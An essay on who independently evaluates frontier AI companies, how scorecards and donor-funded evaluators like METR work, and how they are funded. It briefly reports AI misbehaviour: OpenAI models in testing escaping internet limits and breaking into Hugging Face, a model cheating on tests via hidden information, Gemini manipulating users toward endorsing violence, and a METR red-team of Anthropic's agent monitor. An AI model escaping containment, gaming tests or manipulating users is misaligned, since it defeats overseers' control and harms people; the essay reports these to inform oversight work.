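# Independent evaluation of AI companies: who does it, who pays, and how it can last and grow

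## Who evaluates AI companies today, and what the work requires

Independent evaluation of AI companies means that outsiders check what the companies claim about their models, safety practices and governance. It mostly concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers often publish a system card with a new model, reporting their tests and the risks they know about. Many also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. But developers write both documents themselves, and they earn money by releasing the models.

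Inspectors work on site in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, and accountants from other firms check company accounts, but outside inspection of AI companies is new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and concluded that no one was yet auditing frontier developers with deep access to their confidential information. It did find a growing number of third-party evaluators, organisations separate from both the developer and its customers. Some are non-profits such as METR, some are commercial firms, and governments have also set up their own institutes.

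### Testing a model and evaluating a company

A model test measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. In late 2024, for example, the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their tests included problems from LAB-Bench (biology research), Cybench (hacking exercises) and several families of tasks from METR. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had funded all three sets of problems. Such a test gives a result for one version of one model.

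A governance evaluation assesses how a company manages risk through its policies, staffing, reporting and decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against a list of weighted criteria. One criterion, weighted at 15%, was whether third parties replicate the company's own tests, and OpenAI scored 25% on it. The graders noted that OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators only if it judges that a release needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It commits to replication only if its internal Safety Advisory Group asks for it. The graders reached this score by reading a policy document, without running any model.

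Pre-release tests and reviews of published policies can miss the same problem. In 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weakness was in how OpenAI contained its own models, so a pre-release score would probably have given little warning, and nobody could have found it by reading OpenAI's published policy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a period with access like an employee's. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

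Brundage and colleagues give a more general reason for looking at the whole company. Risk comes from how models, computing hardware and governance interact, so an evaluator who examines only one part can draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. They also found that evaluators focused mostly on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, and that few looked at how companies govern risk.

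### What makes an evaluation independent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that an independent evaluation must meet three conditions together. This is stricter than common usage, in which "independent" often means only that a different organisation carried out the evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must have the practical ability to run the tests and repeat them. They also need institutional continuity, meaning that their organisation, funding and agreements last long enough for them to keep assessing systems over time.

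An evaluator can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a university team that tests a chatbot on free credits may be able to publish whatever it likes but have to stop testing when the credits run out. A contractor with the resources to repeat every test may have no right to publish the results.

For a reader who only wants to know whether to believe a single result, the last two conditions seem to be about capacity rather than independence, because an honest academic's one-off test is independent whether or not she can ever repeat it. They seem to matter more for independence when people rely on evaluators to follow a company through a series of releases, because an evaluator who needs a supplier's goodwill every year has a reason not to offend the supplier. Adan and colleagues concede that the link they report between control of resources and independence is partly built into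 their definition, but they also observe that, in the African projects they studied, control over test design alone never brought more than partial independence.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has proposed a narrower standard. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), it covers model access, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal of evaluators with conflicts of interest. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard applies to a particular evaluation, once the evaluator already has enough access to begin.

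### Five inputs, and who controls them

Every evaluation uses access, money, skilled people, time and computing power, but in very different amounts. Graders who read published policies need little computing power and no special access, while an embedded evaluator needs a lot of access and may need months.

Developers control evaluators' access, which can range from the public product to unreleased models, internal documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few got early or privileged access, typically under confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies preserve this discretion by providing for outside evaluation "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body,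 likewise describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm or supplement a company's own tests "where appropriate". Lawmakers and regulators have begun to limit this discretion. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to bring in qualified external evaluators, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

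AI companies, philanthropic donors and governments pay for outside evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier developer is usually evaluated by outsiders when it agrees to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. The company sets the terms in both cases. Donors also set terms, mainly through the length and purpose of a grant. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable giving, granted $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force that runs tests of AI manipulation for the EU AI Office.

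Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because no supplier can withdraw it at will, and free credits from an AI or cloud company as only partly under the evaluator's control. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether the grant will be renewed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for a shared industry fund on the grounds that donor money is unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale required.

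AI companies employ or contract many of the people with the skills to evaluate them, though no single body controls the supply. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with frontier companies' staff and the evaluators those companies hire. They also worry that people who share employers, friends and schools of thought may share blind spots about which risks matter. Conflict-of-interest forms would not reveal these blind spots. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and audit firms, which would presumably also shrink the pool for a while.

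The developer also largely controls how much time evaluators have, because it picks the release date. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnarounds. Investigations inside a company can be just as hurried. METR and Redwood Research, a research non-profit, worked on site at OpenAI for six days after the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Companies also change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so evaluators need time to repeat their evaluations.

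Computing power has become a serious expense. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is a little under $2 a run, but one pass through a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model. Another team found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how it configured the agent. To test a closed model, one that its developer does not release for others to run, the evaluator has to buy computing power from the company under evaluation or accept it as a gift. METR, for example, uses access and tokens (the units in which companies meter a model's use) that developers have provided.

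### Who does the work now

Companies run most of the evaluations that appear in their own documents. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it found, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 for everyone else.

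The same outside evaluators assess models from multiple developers, and in some cases a developer funds the evaluator that helps assess its models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the outside evaluators. This concentration is significantly greater than chance allocation would produce.

These findings cover only the links that evaluators and funders make public. The effect on the 68% is hard to judge. Brundage and colleagues found that companies sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, or leave them out of the system card, which would make the outside share look smaller than it is. Missing funding disclosures probably have the opposite effect, because an undisclosed payment makes an evaluator look more independent than it is. A count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a three-week investigation.

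System cards leave out most of the work that researchers do on public models after release. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, went looking for that work on seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the labour of the people who label data and moderate content

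One study compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 sources from after release. Third parties produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the remaining 20, developers tested both their own models and other companies'. Annotators scored each source for detail on a scale from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

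I would not read too much into the size of that gap.

The team searched for outside papers by topic, so each paper it included covered the topic being scored, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic the developer skipped. The scores also measure how fully someone reported a test, not the quality of the test.

Developers' reporting has become less thorough over time. Meta reported its bias evaluations well for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Across developers, reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and only about 8% of release reports covered data and moderation labour. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from model developers, and one said that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics,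 or if regulation forces us".

Outside researchers cover bias, harmful content and unequal performance thoroughly. They have produced almost nothing on labour, and they struggle to assess energy use and cost, because developers hold the underlying figures. They also concentrate on prominent American and Chinese models and give less popular ones little scrutiny. More money and staff could correct that imbalance, but outsiders will make little progress on labour and energy until developers disclose the figures or give someone access to them.

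Proposals for who should do this work, and who should pay for it, fall into five groups. A related taxonomy from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, covers who should write tests of models, while the proposals below also cover the evaluation of companies.

- Small teams can grade several companies on the same list of indicators, using public information, and publish the result as a scorecard.
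- Specialist non-profits can test models and review companies on donors' money while refusing payment from the companies they assess.
- Companies can invite evaluators in or hire them, trading some of the evaluator's distance for much deeper access.
- Government institutes can do the testing with public money and public staff.
- Governments can license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and companies can pay for them through a pooled fund, so that no company pays its own evaluator directly.

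## The case for scorecards made by small teams from public information

A small team can grade AI companies without their permission, using information the companies have published, and can release the results whether or not the companies like the grades. The team signs no confidentiality contract and takes no money from the companies, so none of them can delay publication or cancel the next edition.

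*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the fullest arguments for this approach. It scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Wan and colleagues argue that AI researchers mostly measure models, but the companies "make the core decisions that shape the technology". They expect scores to work partly through direct contact with companies and partly by giving journalists, customers, investors and policymakers information they can use.

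The best evidence for these scorecards comes from the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. Every company that appeared in both editions published something new in between, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their main model.

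Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar claim for its AI Safety Index. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first, but more than half answered the latest one, which Tegmark said "shows that they care".

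### How the Future of Life Institute makes the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of a report that appears about twice a year. The institute's staff first chose which companies to assess, using the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They also considered which developers were still investing in the most capable systems, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the staff kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily.

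The staff then choose the indicators. The Summer 2026 edition has 37, in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators, including whether outsiders test models before release)
- current harms (9, including safety benchmarks and serious incidents)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety (4, including plans and research for controlling future models)
- governance and accountability (4, three of them about whistleblowing)
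- information sharing (10, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models)

All but two of these come from the previous edition. The new ones cover how companies respond to serious incidents and what work they do for the military.

The institute reuses a lot of other groups' work, which probably saves it a lot of labour. It takes its safety framework indicators from SaferAI, a French non-profit that also shared its underlying evidence. It also uses a list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, a one-person project, and benchmark results from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, among others.

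The staff gather evidence from system cards, research papers, policies, interviews, testimony and news reports dated up to June 3. They prefer a company's own documents to second-hand accounts, and use investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies don't disclose. They also give the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies tend to follow laws and draft standards, whereas American companies make voluntary pledges.

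On April 20 the institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. This time it also asked them to describe their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and the institute published their answers in full. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply, though xAI had answered the previous survey.

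Seven outside reviewers do the grading. Five are professors: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Each reviewer gets the evidence for the domains they know and gives each company a letter grade per domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The grading scales describe absolute standards, so reviewers don't have to grade on a curve. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain.

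The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety.

The institute's own staff run the project. The Index's introductory note on the institute calls it an independent non-profit but doesn't name its donors, which is a little awkward because the Index asks companies in the same edition who pays their evaluators.

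### AI Lab Watch, a scorecard made by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024. He described it as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me", although Michael Keenan did most of the web development. The site listed actions that AI companies should take to improve safety and graded several companies on them.

Stein-Perlman had wanted the site to attract public attention, but a few weeks before the launch he decided it wouldn't, and he released it largely to get feedback on whether to continue. He also asked for help finding an institution to house it. He thought a scorecard that could reach the public would need a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts who scored by a set process, and he expected someone else to make one soon. The Future of Life Institute published its first Index that November.

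Stein-Perlman kept the project going for more than a year, and its blog became a large part of its value. There he took up questions that a letter grade could hardly settle. He wrote about whether the trust that is supposed to oversee Anthropic has any real power, and argued that companies' evaluation reports mostly fail to support the claims they make.

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard. He redid the content from scratch, and Lightcone, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, designed the site (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). The new version gave percentage scores to seven companies: Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. DeepMind got 26% for planning for the arrival of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic got 14%, and none of the others got more than 1%. No company scored above 5% for protecting its code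 and model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from the most capable thieves.

Four months later, in September 2025, Stein-Perlman was no longer maintaining the site. He posted a notice saying that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. He now researches where philanthropists should give. The institute's staff still used his list of safety research for the Summer 2026 Index, but they had to add what companies had published since he stopped.

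AI Lab Watch shows that one person can start evaluating the whole industry with little money. It was free from company influence but lacked the continuity that Adan and colleagues count as part of independence, because its only author moved on to other work and nobody took over.

### Stanford's transparency index and SaferAI's ratings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a bigger team. Its latest edition, from December 2025, took eight authors at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT a year to produce. A five-member board from outside the author team, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, advises on the design. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) credits the work to university research centres and mentions no outside funder in its account of who made it.

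The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one if it has disclosed a specific piece of information, such as the size of its training data or the outside parties that tested its model. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven did. The team then wrote reports for six more that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to give its first response.

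The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The team also tried using an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to search for information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the humans had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the team still had to check everything.

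SaferAI's ratings are narrower, covering only companies' published safety frameworks, so its raters mainly need to read policy documents closely. It published its first ratings in October 2024 and updated them most recently in July 2026. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the July 2025 edition, which used 65 criteria. A score of 0% meant that a framework did not mention a principle, and 100% meant that the company had carried it out in an exemplary way. Anthropic got the top overall score, 35%, and no company rose above SaferAI's "weak" band. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* later covered 12 companies with the same number of criteria, sorted into four areas based on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks.

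More teams keep starting to assess AI companies. UC Berkeley, for example, produced a separate assessment of companies' risk management in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

### What public evidence rewards

A team that works from public evidence can only grade what companies let people see. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify companies' claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important subjects, such as how much companies spend protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

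Google has probably lost points this way. A reader told Stein-Perlman in 2024 that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but found it hard to write an objective criterion for it based on public information. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said in 2025 that Google had scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments.

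The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI did best on risk assessment in the Summer 2026 Index because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. The Index came out in July, the same month that OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. The survey did find a real, related weakness, because OpenAI was candid. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside tests related to its internal use of models, and it disclosed that the outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Index's recommendations to OpenAI include assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. The other companies said less, so they could not receive the same criticism.

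The institute tries to limit the problem by grading some outcomes as well as documents. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others, including minors. The press brought these cases to light, but it covers big American companies far more closely than it covers companies such as Z.ai.

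Stanford's index avoids the objection because it sets out to measure only disclosure. IBM scored 95 for explaining how it builds its models, so the score should not be read as a safety grade.

### Companies that do not answer

In the Summer 2026 Index, the five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that didn't. This is weak evidence that answering raises a company's rank, because companies that care about safety are probably more willing to fill in a long survey about it, and Mistral and DeepSeek have no published safety framework to grade.

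Still, answering the survey helps a company in at least two ways. The company can supply evidence that is not public, as Meta and Google DeepMind seem to have done with some details of their whistleblowing arrangements. Whether a company answered is also one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so the survey may well have determined which of them came fifth.

In Stanford's index, too, the seven companies that submitted reports averaged about 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Scores also rose by an average of 9.71 points between the first draft and the final version, mostly because companies replied to the draft scores with clarifications or corrections. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. But a company that already publishes a lot can outscore some that cooperate. Anthropic scored 46 without submitting a report, more than Amazon, Google, Meta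 or OpenAI, which all submitted one.

Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in Stanford's index, and the team did not score them. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A small team can grade a company without its consent, but each company that doesn't cooperate adds weeks of searching, so the team grades the ones it thinks matter most.

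### What publicity has changed

Transparency scores rose between 2023 and 2024, but the average fell by 17 points in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%. The team had made many indicators stricter, so it is unclear how far scores from different editions can be compared. But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

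Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that such large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but gain little from a high one. If that's right, scorecards can push low scorers towards the average but can't do much to improve high scorers. It would also help explain why the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to businesses, whose buyers have practical reasons to ask how a model was built.

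Companies have weakened their safety commitments even while several teams were grading them. The institute itself reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Perhaps they would have retreated further without the scorecards, but nobody can check. Tegmark's report of effects inside companies is the most direct evidence for the institute's approach, but he has more reason than anyone to believe in those effects.

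### Where the numbers come from

Readers of AI Lab Watch questioned its percentages as soon as the new version appeared. Stein-Perlman had written that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, so Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why it had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no better design. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the site, added that the numbers helped people find the interesting parts. Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Others in the thread disagreed with him, but nobody answered his question.

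A good question about any scorecard is what a given score means. On Stanford's index, a score of 37 would mean that a company had disclosed 37 of 100 listed items. SaferAI at least defines the two ends of its scale. AI Lab Watch's percentages combined scores on many criteria, weighted by importance, and the site described both the scores and the weights as "largely judgment calls". Stein-Perlman endorsed "the words more than the numbers", which seems like the right way to read the site.

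The AI Safety Index falls somewhere in between. Its reviewers are experts and its evidence is public, but it reports scores to two decimal places even though each reviewer weighs the indicators however they like. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The report also gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C in its summary table and a C+ in its results. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is surely real, but the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud probably isn't.

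### A grader that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute has always been open about wanting governments and companies to act on AI risk. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. When the Summer 2026 Index came out, Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios pointed out that several panel members, including Russell, Krueger and Maharaj, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, though a company could have excellent safety practices and still oppose the ban.

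Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. The complaint is partly fair. One indicator covers protections against fine-tuning, the further training that can strip out a model's safeguards, and a developer has little control over that once it releases the weights. But Alibaba Cloud also releases open models and finished three places above Mistral. Mistral lost marks for having no safety framework and for playing down frontier risks, neither of which results from releasing weights.

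The institute answers the charge of bias by noting that it left all scoring to outside reviewers, even where it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. It averages the grades so that no one reviewer decides the result, and it publishes the evidence so that readers can check it. It concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

That answer deals with only part of the problem. The institute still chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, and a panel less worried about superintelligence might have given much better grades for existential safety. Its ranking of the companies would probably have differed less. Stanford's researchers, who were measuring something different, also placed Anthropic above Google, OpenAI and Meta and put xAI and Mistral near the bottom. Since both teams relied heavily on companies' published documents, that agreement is better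 evidence against political bias than against bias towards companies that disclose more.

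## The case for donor-funded evaluators that refuse company money

Specialist non-profits can go further than scorecard teams by running their own tests and sometimes reading confidential documents, which requires highly paid staff. METR, probably the best known, funds this work with donations and refuses money from the companies it assesses.

METR's *Why donate?* argues that money from independent donors lets METR pursue "the most promising research directions" and helps keep its research accurate. METR's record supports the first claim. Its randomised trial found that experienced open-source developers overestimate how much AI tools help their productivity. A company that sells coding assistants would have had little reason to commission that study. METR also found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. This is its best-known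 result and is now a standard input to forecasts of AI's effects, but no developer needed it to release a product.

Donations also mean that no company can withhold a fee because it dislikes a finding. METR has published some unwelcome findings. For example, it found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

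But donor funding protects METR's opinions better than its access to evidence, because a company can still control what it shows. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, the companies could then approve what non-public evidence was published.

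Like METR, the research non-profit FAR.AI has gotten results this way. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which has since given FAR.AI $500,000 for related tests and so has some reason to present the work as a success. Still, it shows an outside group raising a question that most developers weren't asking, since Google is the only major developer whose safety framework formally tracks manipulation.

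### How METR became a separate organisation

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The team, then called ARC Evals, announced in September 2023 that it would leave. In December it became a standalone non-profit and took its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

METR's early dealings with companies were informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes trial pre-release evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. These companies had also given METR some non-public access and computing credits. METR wanted evaluators to have formal arrangements with commitments on access, but admitted, "We do not yet have such arrangements". It has since worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar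 to an employee's.

METR still needs companies' permission to do its work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, argues that METR's financial independence "shifted the problem rather than solving it", because companies can refuse access whenever they like. That is true, but an evaluator that needs a company for both access and salaries is in a weaker position than one that needs it only for access.

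### Where the money comes from

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organiser TED that brings wealthy donors together to fund a few projects each year. In October 2024 the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR received about $17 million of that, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. The Audacious Project's members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, so METR was reaching donors well outside the small circle that usually funds work on AI risk.

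METR's tax filing for 2024, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists $13,603,035 in contributions, or 99.7% of its revenue. The rest was investment income, and METR earned nothing from selling services. It spent $8.2 million and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that rate.

METR is now in a much stronger position. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months, more than five times the contributions it received in all of 2024. It plans to spend the money on studying what AI agents can do by themselves, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, testing companies' monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. The commitments may cover several years, so they are a poor guide to METR's annual budget.

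METR needs this much partly because it hires from the same pool as the companies. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an online post, Barnes explains that METR checks the arguments developers make for the safety of their models. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and built its safeguards, so METR wants people who might otherwise work for the developers. The highest-paid member of its technical staff in the 2024 filing received $243,560. By 2026 METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, and Barnes said it was short of suitable people rather than money.

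### What METR refuses and what it accepts

The current rules, as METR describes them, are:

- It has not accepted funding from AI companies.
- It cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.
- It accepts free model access and tokens from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.
- It earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

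The UK government's AI Security Institute is also one of METR's donors. Government money creates a different conflict of interest, because it gives METR a reason to be gentle with the agencies that fund it but not with Anthropic or OpenAI.

METR used to accept gifts from AI company employees. In her post, which seems to date from 2025, Barnes said METR was open to such gifts within limits. For example, the donors could not be senior decision-makers, and the gifts had to make up less than half of METR's funding. She cited this policy and METR's free access to models to show that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The old funding limit was generous, since company employees could have supplied almost half the budget.

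Some of the same money may still reach METR under the stricter rule. METR takes grants from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy, a group that advises large donors. An employee who gives to such a fund and lets its managers choose the grants has not directed a donation to METR. This could soon matter a lot more, because in January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates at up to $37.8 billion. They named no recipients.

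Free tokens are harder to judge. METR calls them "significant" in its account of its funding but doesn't give their value. Testing agents is expensive, so the tokens may well be worth more than some of its donations. If a company withdrew its tokens, the main effect would be to stop METR from testing that company's models. METR could still pay its staff, so the tokens give the company less power over METR than a cash grant of the same size would. This would be easier to check if METR published the amounts.

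METR also says it reduces conflicts of interest among its staff where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Barnes, its founder, sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which restricts what a former employee can say against the company. She later wrote that the agreement was probably unenforceable and that OpenAI had told her informally it would release her from the clause. Such an agreement is awkward for the founder of an independent evaluator, and a rule about donations would not cover it.

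### AVERI and Epoch AI draw the line elsewhere

Other non-profits in the field take money that METR would refuse. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it planned to spend on 14 staff and two years of operations (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The full $13 million would come to about $464,000 per staff member per year, including overheads.

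AVERI accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, provided they are not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That defence is reasonable, because people who give to a group that wants to inspect their employer are probably not trying to protect the employer. But METR's rule is easier for an outsider to apply, because it doesn't require guessing a donor's motives.

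Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* discloses that no donor supplies a majority of AVERI's funding and that several AI companies have offered it API credits for using their models. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in AVERI's success because it sells AI insurance and writes standards for it, and auditors could check whether its customers comply. AVERI is a think tank that promotes auditing and plans only pilot audits of its own, so its looser rules matter less than they would at METR.

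Epoch AI, a non-profit that publishes data on AI progress and runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, accepts company money openly. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI and developed FrontierMath with OpenAI. Before taking a contract, it considers whether it would have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It charges at least as much as industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising its partners. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and a portfolio like Epoch AI's could easily include Google's parent company.

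A good objection to METR's approach is that it subsidises wealthy companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, yet charitable donors pay the salaries of the METR staff who check its risk reports. If donors will always pay, companies have less reason to budget for outside evaluation, and money spent on one wealthy developer's models isn't available for subjects that no company would fund. Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite position. Its *Our norms* says that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and that it refuses other grants or investments from them.

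### A few large donors

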